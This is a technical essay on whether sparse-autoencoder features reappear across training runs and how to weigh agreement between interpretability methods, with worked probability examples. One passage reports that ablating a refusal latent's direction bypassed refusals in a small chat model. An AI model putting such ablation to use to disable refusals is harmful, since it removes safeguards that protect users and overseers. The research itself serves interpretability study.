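A single repeat gives only a yes or a no for each latent. Paulo and Belrose went on to train nine SAEs in total. Suppose every latent had the same 42% chance of turning up in each new run. The share that turned up in none of the other eight would then be

0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013,

or about 1%. The actual share was about 35%. So latents must differ a great deal in how reproducible they are, and the 42% is an average over some that return nearly every time and others that hardly ever do. The share found in only one run fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added runs, and the curve that fitted best levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would never find a counterpart.

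Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the residual stream of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, again changing only the seed. For latent i in one of these SAEs, the *reappearance rate* is

p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a latent whose cosine with latent i is at least 0.7) / 95.

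The rate at which a latent reappears has a standard error of at most about 0.05 with 95 comparisons. The average rate across latents was about 0.75. Roughly 52% of latents were *stable*, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were *unstable*, reappearing in at most 5%.

The descriptions of stable latents tended to be better than those of unstable ones, and of a different kind. A typical stable latent was active on phrases expressing purpose, such as "so as to", while a typical unstable one was active on words starting with "Tor". The word "substring" occurred in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. After seeing 100 labelled examples, GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy. The citation latent doesn't fit this pattern well, since its description is about legal context and not just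 a string of letters. Paulo and Belrose also found that latents shared by more runs had higher scores on average, but many latents that appeared in only one run had high scores too, so a good description is weak evidence that another run will find the same latent.

Rare latents are generally less reproducible. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) matched latents between runs on Pythia-160M in *Position*, a paper arguing that consistency should be a standard test for SAEs. Latents active fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active ones. But Paulo and Belrose found a fair number of frequently active latents with no counterpart in any other run.

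### Why the percentages differ so much

Published figures for reproducibility range from about 30% to over 90%. Some of this reflects the SAEs and some of it the measure.

Song and colleagues reported a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs, which sounds hard to reconcile with 42%. Their measure is the average similarity under the best one-to-one pairing of n latents:

PW-MCC = (1/n) × max over pairings π of Σᵢ |cos(dᵢ, d′π(i))|

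The 0.80 is an average similarity, so it doesn't tell us what share of the latents reappeared. The same average could come from 80% perfect matches and 20% perpendicular ones, or from a similarity of 0.80 for every latent, in which case all of them would pass a threshold of 0.7. About 83% of the pairs were above 0.58. The dictionaries were half the size of those Paulo and Belrose used, came from a different part of the network, and didn't have to match on the encoder side. Song and colleagues also tried several settings and reported the ones with the highest consistency, so 0.80 is what careful tuning can achieve rather than what to expect from an SAE trained for another purpose.

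*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average similarity to the nearest latent, the share of latents that have a neighbour with similarity above 0.7, and the share that also pass a stricter two-sided test.

The threshold is also a choice. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. A hard cutoff can also make the results for individual features unstable. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries on artificial data with known features. Across three seeds, 55% of the features switched between "recovered" and "not recovered" at the threshold they used, while the average similarity moved by at most 0.0054. They didn't test real language models, but borderline cases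 should cause the same problem there. With a cutoff of 0.7, similarities of 0.69 and 0.10 both count as failures, even though they are very different results.

The type of SAE matters too. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents. The JumpReLU type learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variation accounted for | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
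|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAEs were the most reproducible, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between ReLU SAEs than between TopK ones. Song and colleagues, however, found that TopK SAEs were among the most reproducible and ordinary ReLU SAEs were less so. They attribute the low average reproducibility of their ReLU SAEs partly to many latents that were almost never active. The three studies differ in their networks, settings and measures, so it isn't clear that any type is more reproducible in general.

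Longer training helps up to a point. In the TopK setting, the share of unstable features fell early in training, then levelled off at about 8% and remained there even after ten billion tokens.

### Different axes for the same space

When a latent fails to reappear, it is natural to conclude that it was noise. But two dictionaries can contain the same information and share no latents at all. Take a space with three dimensions, and suppose that one run returns the three coordinate axes

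(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

and another run returns

a = (2, 2, −1)/3, b = (−1, 2, 2)/3, c = (2, −1, 2)/3.

The vectors a, b and c have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so they span the whole space just as the axes do. The first axis, for example, is exactly (2a − b + 2c)/3. But the cosines between a and the three axes are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3, and b and c have the same values in a different order. Each latent from the second run therefore has a highest similarity of about 0.67 to any latent from the first, so the share that counts as found again is zero with a threshold of 0.7 and 100% with a threshold of 0.65.

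The choice of axes isn't always arbitrary. If the network's activity usually lay along one coordinate axis at a time, an SAE that had learned the axes would usually need only one active latent per token. An SAE that had learned a, b and c would need more, and it could not produce the −b in the formula above, because a latent's activation is never negative. Training should then favour the axes. The ambiguity is serious only where the activity does little to make training favour one set of directions over another.

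Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial case of this kind by planting 100 features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Each artificial activation was the sum of eight features, so on average 1.6 came from the plane. Many different pairs of directions in a plane can add up to the same point, so an SAE has little information for separating the twenty. The SAEs recovered the eighty unrelated features in nearly every run. Latents for the features in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25 and matched the planted directions poorly, even though the SAEs had found the plane itself.

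GPT-2 shows signs of the same thing. In each run, the effective number of dimensions of the unstable latents was about 60% of the layer's total, compared with 80% for the stable latents. That is still several hundred dimensions, and two subspaces that large would overlap considerably by chance. Better evidence comes from keeping only the most important dimensions of one run's unstable latents, which accounted for the unstable latents of other runs almost as well as for that run's own. Similarly, a classifier trained to pick out unstable directions in one run did about as well on another. The unstable latents therefore occupied fairly similar subspaces across runs, although their individual directions differed. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

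Some unstable latents may matter little. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen latents from the reconstruction, fed the result back into GPT-2, and measured how much worse its predictions became. They removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44%). The unstable latents they removed were therefore active about 1.6 times as often in total, yet removing them worsened predictions much less. But this is an average over many latents on ordinary web text, so one unstable latent could still be important in the few passages where it is active.

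These results suggest that both SAEs may have devoted several latents to legal text but divided it up differently, which could explain the citation latent's poor match in the second run. Paulo and Belrose give three examples of latents with good descriptions in the first run and poor matches in the second, and all three concern legal text: the citation latent, one for abbreviated place and institution names in legal citations (similarity 0.44), and one for common words in formal legal language (0.27). Three hand-picked examples can't establish this explanation. An easy test would be to take the latents in the second dictionary that are active on "410 U.S. 113" and check whether some combination of them separates Supreme Court citations from sentences about U.S. exports as well as the original latent does. If it did, Pythia would plausibly represent the distinction, and the mistake would be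 to call one latent *the* feature for it.

If a second run finds no matching feature, a report based on the first run could still claim that the layer contains information that distinguishes Supreme Court citations. The claim that this direction is the network's unit for country names in those citations would be much harder to defend.

### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, and this choice affects both what the SAE finds and how reproducible those findings are. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds fell as the number of latents grew. Their lowest figure, 30%, came from SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, although this network is also much larger than Pythia-160M. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports a similar decline, from 92% with 512 latents to 87% with 4,096 and 54% with 32,768. The largest SAE in that comparison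 also had twice as many latents active at a time, which by itself tends to reduce overlap.

Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough dictionary would contain all of a network's features, using GPT-2 and SAEs of eight sizes from 768 to 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's reconstruction was also considerably worse on text where this latent was active. When Leask and colleagues added latents like this to the smaller SAE, one at a time, its reconstruction tended to improve. Adding latents that already had a close counterpart tended to make it worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. So a smaller dictionary can be incomplete, lacking latents that carry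 real information about the network's activity.

Larger dictionaries can also learn latents for combinations of features that the network represents separately. Suppose a network has three colour features and three shape features. A small SAE can learn six latents, one for each feature, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with one. The second solution is sparser, which lowers the training loss, even though the network has no separate feature for blue squares.

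To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 directions of an existing one. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions. Splitting a latent into parts also doesn't by itself prove that the parts are more fundamental than the original latent, since the meta-SAE is subject to the same pressure towards sparsity as any other SAE.

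The citation latent, described as a country name *in* a Supreme Court citation, also sounds like a combination. If it were an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions, one for "country name" and one for "Supreme Court citation", its cosine with each would be 0.71, just above the usual threshold. An equal mixture of three perpendicular directions would have a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as missing from any dictionary that listed the three separately.

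Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right, and recommend trying several and choosing the one that suits the task. This is sensible for someone who wants a useful tool, but it means that the answer to whether a particular feature exists may depend on a setting that has nothing to do with the network. A latent that persists across sizes is a better candidate for a real feature. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, about 48% of the latents in the dictionary of 32,768 had matches in all the larger dictionaries.

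### More data and different data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only slightly worse than the reference SAE's, but just 2% of the latents had a strict match in the reference dictionary. With 50 million, 29% did. Explanation scores didn't improve consistently with more data and were sometimes higher with less. Someone who checked only reconstruction and explanation scores could therefore stop training long before the individual latents had become stable. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss.

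Ghosh and colleagues also proved when more data should make two dictionaries converge. The runs must share the same objective, the data must represent that objective accurately, training must reach the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of the latents. More data reduces sampling error, but it can't make the runs converge if several dictionaries are equally good, as with the twenty features in a plane.

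Changing the kind of data can have a larger effect than adding more of it. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs on the same layer of the small model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with identical settings and 400 million tokens each. They trained one on general text, mostly from the web, and the other on conversations with chatbots, then looked for latents related to refusing harmful requests.

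The comparison was with a *refusal direction*, the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. The SAE trained on conversations had a latent that was active mainly at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. Removing this latent's direction from the model's activity bypassed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction. In the SAE trained on general text, the closest latent was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and removing it was less effective. It took more than 32 latents from this SAE to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the conversation-trained SAE did.

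A researcher with only the general-text SAE might have wrongly concluded that the model had no compact representation of refusal, because harmful requests to a chatbot are rare in that SAE's training data. Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE on each dataset, so some of the difference could come from the seed. But they also trained a pair of SAEs on the base model (Qwen before chat training), and again the one trained on conversations had the latent closest to the refusal direction.

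### Repeating the description

So far, finding the feature again has meant training a new SAE, but one can also keep the SAE and repeat only the step in which a language model describes its latents and receives a score. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* for about 250 latents at a time, in SAEs on Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. They varied the text the examples came from, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions.

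Average scores barely changed when the text changed, but the ranking of individual latents was unstable. On Pythia, the average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four very different collections of text. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new random sample from the same text, the ten latents with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as two random groups of ten would, which for 250 latents is 0.4 latents on average. The same was true of simulation scores.

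They summarized the reliability of each score as

ICC = (variance between latents) / (variance between latents + variance within latents)

where the variance within latents is how much the same latent's score changes from one repeat to the next. A value of 1 would mean that a latent always gets the same score, and they treat anything below 0.5 as poor. For detection scores on Pythia, the ICC was 0.82 when only the wording of the description changed, 0.75 when a different model wrote it, and 0.18 when the sample of examples changed.

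This is a problem for the common practice of showing a paper's "most interpretable" latents, since another sample might have produced a different list. The citation latent's own score may be less affected. With 200 test snippets per latent, the sampling error is only about 0.03. The middle half of the latents in that dictionary scored between 0.62 and 0.80, a much wider range, so new test snippets should not reorder them very much. Replacing the 40 snippets from which the language model wrote the description could change the score more. Because of how Paulo and Belrose selected the latent, its score in a repeat test would probably be somewhat below 0.865.

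### Reproducible artifacts

A latent that reappears in every run is less likely to be an artifact. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, but many of the latents' descriptions still scored highly. Checking stability can therefore catch some artifacts that explanation scores miss. But repeated runs of one method share everything except what the researcher chose to vary, so any error caused by what they share will also repeat.

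Training an SAE twice with the same seed, data and settings should give the same dictionary, with nearly 100% reproducibility, whether or not its latents mean anything. A milder version of this problem arose when Balagansky and colleagues matched latents between SAEs on neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, with encouraging results. Paulo and Belrose later learned from Google DeepMind, which had trained these SAEs, that all of them started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think the good matches probably depended on the shared seed.

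Runs can also agree because they share a training loss. If the loss favours a single latent for blue squares over separate latents for colour and shape, it does so whatever the seed, and many runs may find the same unit even though the network doesn't use it. More seeds would only make the agreement look stronger, so changing the dictionary's size or required sparsity would be a better test.

The data can have the same effect on a label. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose a masculine word could then stand for "doctor" or "male", and examples from that text can't show which. The model is biased if the neuron stands for "doctor", but may not be if it stands for "male". An SAE trained on the same text could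 find the same latent with every seed, and its label would still be ambiguous. Finding the right label would require sentences about women who are doctors and men who aren't.

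## Why agreement between different methods counts, and when it does not

Retraining an SAE cannot expose an error that all the runs share, but a method with different weaknesses might. If that method finds the same feature, the first result is less likely to be due to error.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, a paper on psychological tests, Campbell and Fiske (1959) put reliability and validity at opposite ends of one scale. *Reliability* is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by very similar methods, and *validity* is agreement between attempts by very different methods. Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differ only in their random seed are near the reliability end. For any other pair of methods, it matters how different they really are.

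### The argument from coincidence

Hacking's 1983 chapter *Microscopes* gives a well-known example. Electron microscopes show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets, and the biologist Richard Skaer expected to prove that these were artifacts of the microscope. He put slices of platelet on a tiny metal grid with a letter in each square, so that he could find the same spot again. After photographing the slices with the electron microscope, he stained them with a fluorescent dye and looked at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope. The dots were in the same places, and within five minutes he knew he had been wrong.

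The two microscopes rely on almost entirely different physical processes. Hacking argues that it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both kept showing the same arrangement of dots when the dots weren't in the platelets.

The microscopes' agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence because they showed the same arrangement of dots. Suppose we divide a picture into 100 small areas, ten of which contain a dot. A second process that put dots in ten areas at random would match the first picture about once in 17 trillion tries. If the microscopes had agreed only that there were some dots, a coincidence would have been quite likely. Two interpretability methods that both return "a deception feature" provide similarly weak agreement, unless someone checks that the two features respond to the same passages.

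Hacking grants that such evidence isn't conclusive. Both microscopes also imaged the same slices, so damage from preparation could have appeared in both pictures, as with mesosomes, supposed structures in bacteria (discussed in a later section).

William Wimsatt gave the general account of robustness analysis in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981; reprinted in Soler et al., *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*, 2012). A researcher derives or measures something in several independent ways, looks for what stays the same across them, works out the conditions under which it does, and explains any failures.

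Wimsatt compares a chain of reasoning with a set of parallel routes to the same conclusion. If each of m steps fails independently with probability p, the chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. If m routes each fail independently with probability p, they all fail with probability pᵐ. With p = 0.1 and m = 5, the chain fails about 41% of the time, while all five routes fail together once in 100,000 times. A report based on one SAE is a chain, since someone has to collect the activations, train the SAE, pick a latent, describe it and score the description.

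Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2016), in *Evidential Diversity and the Triangulation of Phenomena*, defend a narrower version of the argument, in which scientists use several methods to find out whether a result is an artifact of one of them. Combining these accounts gives an argument with four premises:

1. The methods measure the same thing.
2. Each method is more likely to find the thing if it is there than if it isn't.
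3. The methods go wrong for different reasons, so an error in one doesn't make the same error in another more likely.
4. Their results match in enough detail that a chance match is improbable.

If all four hold, agreement makes the result more probable than either method could alone.

The first premise is not trivial. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) points out that researchers use "feature" both for a *vehicle*, the internal pattern that carries information, and for its *content*, what the pattern represents. A probe and an SAE could agree on the content, that a layer represents deception, but disagree on the vehicle by returning nearly perpendicular directions for it. This can happen if the network holds the same information in two places.

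The third premise fails in ways that are hard to notice. Wimsatt's example is group selection, which is natural selection between groups of organisms rather than individuals. In the 1970s, biologists had a dozen mathematical models of it, and almost all of them implied that it should rarely matter. Michael Wade then found in experiments with flour beetles that group selection could overpower opposing individual selection under a wide range of conditions. He also found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which made group selection look weaker. One was that a single gene controls the trait. All twelve models made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all five. Some of the biologists who built the models supported group selection, so bias against the idea doesn't explain the agreement. Wimsatt thinks the biologists shared habits of simplification that seemed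 too natural to question.

### Reading a table of concepts and methods

A correlation between two methods is hard to interpret without something to compare it to. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommended measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulating all the correlations. Measures of the same trait should agree, which is *convergent validity*. They should also agree more with each other than with measures of other traits, which is *discriminant validity*.

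A researcher could do this for features by recording four numbers for each of 1,000 passages. Two are the outputs of probes for deception and negation, and two are the activations of SAE latents described as "deception" and "negation". The correlations in this table are invented. Those in parentheses compare a measure with a repeat of itself, such as a probe trained on new examples or the matching latent from another seed.

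| | Deception probe | Negation probe | Deception latent | Negation latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Negation probe | 0.45 | (0.95) | | |
| Deception latent | 0.55 | 0.20 | (0.85) | |
| Negation latent | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | (0.90) |

The two measures of deception correlate at 0.55 and the two measures of negation at 0.60, so the methods agree to some extent. Pairs that share neither a concept nor a method correlate at 0.20 and 0.25. If these correlations had been as high as 0.55, the agreement on deception would have meant little. Pairs that share only a method correlate at 0.45 and 0.40, which is higher than 0.20 or 0.25, so part of what each method measures comes from the method rather than the concept. Perhaps both probes respond to long passages. But the correlations between measures of the same concept are higher still, so the table supports deception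 and negation being two separate features. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the concepts to relate to each other in the same pattern whichever method one uses, but checking this takes at least three concepts.

Suppose the deception probe had correlated at 0.70 with the *negation* latent and still at 0.55 with the deception latent. A report with only the 0.55 figure would have looked just as good, but the full table would have shown that the probe was probably responding to denials.

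Campbell and Fiske found that few published tests did well on this kind of table. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. Three tests of "social intelligence" correlated with each other at 0.23 to 0.31, and at 0.29 to 0.40 with tests of general mental alertness that used a different kind of task. There was little reason to believe the social intelligence tests measured a separate ability.

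The same approach works on current AI benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. Benchmarks with the same format sometimes agreed more than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Rankings on BBQ-accuracy, which is supposed to measure social bias, correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

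Even a good table can rule out only the alternatives it includes. The invented results above would distinguish deception from negation, but the "deception" feature could still be about fiction or sarcasm.

### What a second positive result is worth

In the example with five parallel routes, the chance that every route fails is one in 100,000. The chance that a conclusion they all support is false is different, because it also depends on how plausible the conclusion was beforehand and how often each method finds features that aren't there.

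Suppose the prior probability that a network has some feature is 0.2. Each method finds the feature with probability h = 0.8 if it is there (the hit rate), and with probability f = 0.2 if it isn't (the false-alarm rate). After one positive result, the probability of the feature is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5.

The prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. A positive result multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio* h/f = 4, which makes them even. A second, independent positive result multiplies them by 4 again, giving odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8.

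Now suppose that with probability c the second method merely repeats the first one's result, right or wrong, and is otherwise independent. The likelihood ratio for two positive results is

(ch + (1 − c)h²) / (cf + (1 − c)f²).

With c = 0.5 this is 0.72/0.12 = 6, and the probability is 0.6, so the second method adds 0.1 instead of 0.3. With c = 0.1 the probability is about 0.75, and with c = 1 it stays at 0.5.

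Agreement among more methods is not always stronger evidence that a feature is real. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the other methods just repeat the first one. The probability that the feature is real is then about 0.84 if four methods all find it, but only about 0.69 if ten do. Ten independent methods that each detect a real feature 80% of the time would all find it only 11% of the time, so agreement among all ten suggests that the others are repeating the first.

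These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The feature is either there or not, and both methods are looking for the same one.
- The hit and false-alarm rates are known, and are the same for both methods.
- Apart from the copying, the results are independent *once we know whether the feature is there*. Without that condition the results should be correlated, because a real feature would cause both of them.
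- The researcher chose what to compare in advance and reports the negative results too.

The last assumption often fails with large dictionaries. If someone searches 131,072 latents for one that matches a probe, they may be likely to find a match whether or not the SAE has found the feature. The search's false-alarm rate is then close to its hit rate, so a match adds almost no evidence.

### Which interpretability methods are really different

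Like an SAE, a *transcoder* uses a small number of active latents, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. The refusal direction in the last section was a *difference-of-means direction*, which researchers can calculate for any concept with labelled examples.

| Method | What it works from | Straight directions? | Favours sparsity? | Source of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
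| SAE | Activations at one point | Yes | Yes | Explaining model or analyst, afterwards |
| Transcoder | Activations before and after an MLP | Yes | Yes | Explaining model or analyst, afterwards |
| Linear probe | Labelled activations | Yes | Not usually | Analyst, beforehand |
| Difference of means | Labelled activations | Yes | No | Analyst, beforehand |
| Automated explanation | Text that activates a latent | Inherited | Inherited | Explaining model |

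A linear probe and a difference-of-means direction are nearly one method if they use the same examples. One standard way to fit a linear classifier gives the direction

Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations with and without the concept, and Σ describes how the activations vary around those averages. If they vary equally in all directions, this is the same direction as μ₁ − μ₀. Even if they don't, both methods would make the same mistake on a set of examples in which every deceptive sentence contained a denial.

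An SAE and a transcoder differ somewhat more, because a transcoder's latents have to help predict what the MLP computes and so are less likely to represent patterns that the MLP ignores. But both methods favour sparse solutions, so they could produce the same spurious latent for blue squares. Researchers also usually train them on similar text and have a language model describe the results.

An SAE and a probe are a better pair because the SAE is trained without the labels, and the probe isn't trained to rebuild the activations from a few parts. This advantage disappears if the researcher uses the probe's labelled examples to pick the latent, because errors in the labels then affect both the probe and the choice of latent. She should choose the latent before looking at those examples, or compare it with the probe on new ones.

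An automated explanation only describes a latent that the SAE has already found, so it isn't a second detection of the feature. A report that "both the SAE and the explanation score support the feature" rests on one method and a check of the latent's label.

All five methods assume that features are straight directions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, mention that SAEs depend on a specific linear account of what a feature is, which interpretability in general doesn't require. If a network represented the days of the week as a circle, every method in the table could return a direction that captured part of the circle. Their agreement wouldn't show that the network uses that direction as a unit, just as the agreement of twelve models didn't show that group selection is weak.

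Whether two methods are independent also depends on the claim they are used to support. Kuorikoski and Marchionni give an example from brain imaging. Functional MRI tracks oxygen in the blood, while MEG picks up the currents that neurons produce. The two are fairly independent evidence that a brain area is active, but much less independent as evidence of what the area does, because both rely on the same hypotheses about which functions are located where. Similarly, an SAE and a transcoder might give fairly independent evidence that a pattern exists. But if the same language model then describes both latents as "deception", the two descriptions are close to a single piece of evidence about what the pattern means.

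Outside the study of internal features, people often treat related methods as independent sources of evidence. *XALIGN* (2026) presents a tool for comparing methods that score how much each *input* contributed to a prediction. On German credit data, three such methods, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME, gave similar patterns for loan length and size. The paper takes this as stronger evidence that the explanation isn't an artifact of one technique. That is reasonable up to a point, but TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate the same kind of quantity, Shapley values. Comparing their results can reveal a calculation error in one of them, but it can't show whether Shapley values are the right thing to calculate.

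In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence that two things go together from evidence that changing one changes the other. SAEs, probes and explanation scores provide only the first kind, so however well they agree, showing that the network uses the feature still requires an intervention.

### One reliable method or several weak ones

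The philosopher Robert Hudson argues that agreement between different methods has no value. Kuorikoski and Marchionni present his argument as a dilemma. If one of the methods is reliable, we don't need the others, and if none is, adding more unreliable methods doesn't help.

Hudson is right about methods that are no better than chance. If h = f, the likelihood ratio is 1 however many such methods agree. A single good method can also give stronger evidence than two mediocre ones. With a hit rate of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, one positive result raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the two independent methods above. But agreement among three of those mediocre methods would raise it to 0.94, and adding one of them to the good method would raise it to 0.98. Kuorikoski and Marchionni reply that reliability is a matter of degree, and that imperfect but useful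 methods can add to each other's evidence if their errors are roughly independent.

Hudson also thinks that in the historical cases philosophers cite, scientists were using the second method to test the first. Agreement can be evidence for the result or evidence that a method is reliable. The more researchers already know about their methods, the more they can learn about the result from an agreement. But they can't count the same agreement twice, by first concluding from a match with a probe that the SAE is reliable and then trusting the latent more because it came from a reliable SAE. Kuorikoski and Marchionni think that agreement gives no good grounds for accepting the result if both the result and the methods are very doubtful, perhaps for similar reasons. This may be true of some reports that compare one untested method with another.

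Bovens and Hartmann (2002) raised a more surprising problem, which is that repeating one method can sometimes confirm a hypothesis *more* than using two. In a simple version of their model, an instrument is reliable with probability r, and is then always right. Otherwise it gives a positive result with probability a, regardless of the truth. Take r = a = 0.2, and a prior of 0.2 as before. Positive results from two separate instruments multiply the odds by

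((r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a))² = (0.36/0.16)² ≈ 5.1,

which gives a probability of 0.56. Two positive results from the *same* instrument multiply them by

(r + (1 − r)a²) / ((1 − r)a²) = 0.232/0.032 = 7.25,

which gives 0.64. An instrument that answered at random would rarely give two positive results in a row, so the second one is evidence that the instrument works.

This depends on the unreliable instrument giving a new random answer on every run. If it instead made the same mistake each time, as an SAE would if the mistake came from its loss or training data, the second positive result would add nothing, and the probability would stay at 0.36, as it was after the first. The better strategy therefore depends on which error is the concern. Scoring a latent again on new samples of text is a good way to test whether its high explanation score came from a lucky sample, but a different kind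 of method is better for testing whether the loss created the latent.

### When the methods disagree

Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher, objects that, in practice, different methods often give conflicting results, and there is no general rule for weighing them against each other. An argument that works only when methods agree may not apply often.

Methods that score inputs often disagree. *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026) compared five of them on models that read DNA. The scores for individual positions in a sequence correlated at less than 0.4 between any two methods, and for some pairs the correlation was close to zero. Researchers who use only one of these methods could reach quite different conclusions depending on which one they pick.

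Some of these conflicts may not be real. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods are meant to compute the same quantity. It recommends checking first that they explain the same output and divide the input into the same parts, then that they make the same assumptions about what it means to remove an input, and then how large their approximation errors are. A conflict that remains after these checks is real. Similarly, a probe that can read deception from a layer doesn't contradict an SAE that has no latent for it. The probe shows that the information is available, while the SAE may have reached a lower training loss by rebuilding the activations without such a latent.

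For conflicts that remain, the earlier calculation gives a partial answer to Stegenga. If one method finds the feature and an equally good one doesn't, the likelihood ratio is

(h/f) × ((1 − h)/(1 − f)) = 4 × 0.25 = 1,

and the probability goes back to 0.2. Now suppose that the second method misses most real features, with a hit rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Its negative result multiplies the odds by only 0.7/0.95 ≈ 0.74, and the probability falls from 0.5 to about 0.42. The TopK SAE that recovered 43% of the planted directions in an earlier example would be a weak witness of this second kind, especially for rare features.

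We can weigh conflicting results if we know how often each method errs. Null networks and planted features can provide rough estimates of these error rates. Without such estimates, it may be rational to suspend judgment when methods conflict, as Kuorikoski and Marchionni accept.

Campbell and Fiske suggest three possible explanations when two methods disagree. Both methods may be inadequate, one may be measuring something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. The third would be a discovery about the network. If a probe for "deception" worked well but different latents activated on lies, bluffs and false promises, the network might not group these together as the English word does.

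### Testing whether errors are independent

Stegenga also objects to the requirement that methods be independent. To know that two methods are independent, we would have to know which of their background assumptions are doubtful, and we have no general way to identify these. Kuorikoski and Marchionni answer that scientists don't need a general criterion, because they can investigate particular errors by experiment. Researchers long distrusted functional MRI because nobody fully understood the physics behind its signal. An experiment convinced them by showing that direct electrical stimulation of a macaque's brain reliably produced the expected images.

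Kuorikoski and Marchionni make a similar reply to Jonah Schupbach, who thinks that full independence is rare and that scientists mostly eliminate rival explanations one at a time. They regard his view as compatible with their own. Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in water, is an example of such elimination. Seeing it in several kinds of pollen rules out an effect of one particular kind, but ruling out some vital force in all pollen would require particles that had never been alive. For a neural network feature, Schupbach's view suggests identifying the most likely artifact and choosing a second method that it wouldn't affect.

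It is also possible to measure how much two methods' false alarms overlap, by running both on networks that lack the feature. Suppose an SAE and a probe each give a false alarm in 20% of these networks. If their errors were independent, both should do so in about 0.2² = 4% of them. If both did so in 12%, then c would be 0.5, because

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12,

and their agreement on the real network would be worth much less than it seemed. One would also have to check how often both find a planted feature, because methods can overlap more in their errors than in their successes.

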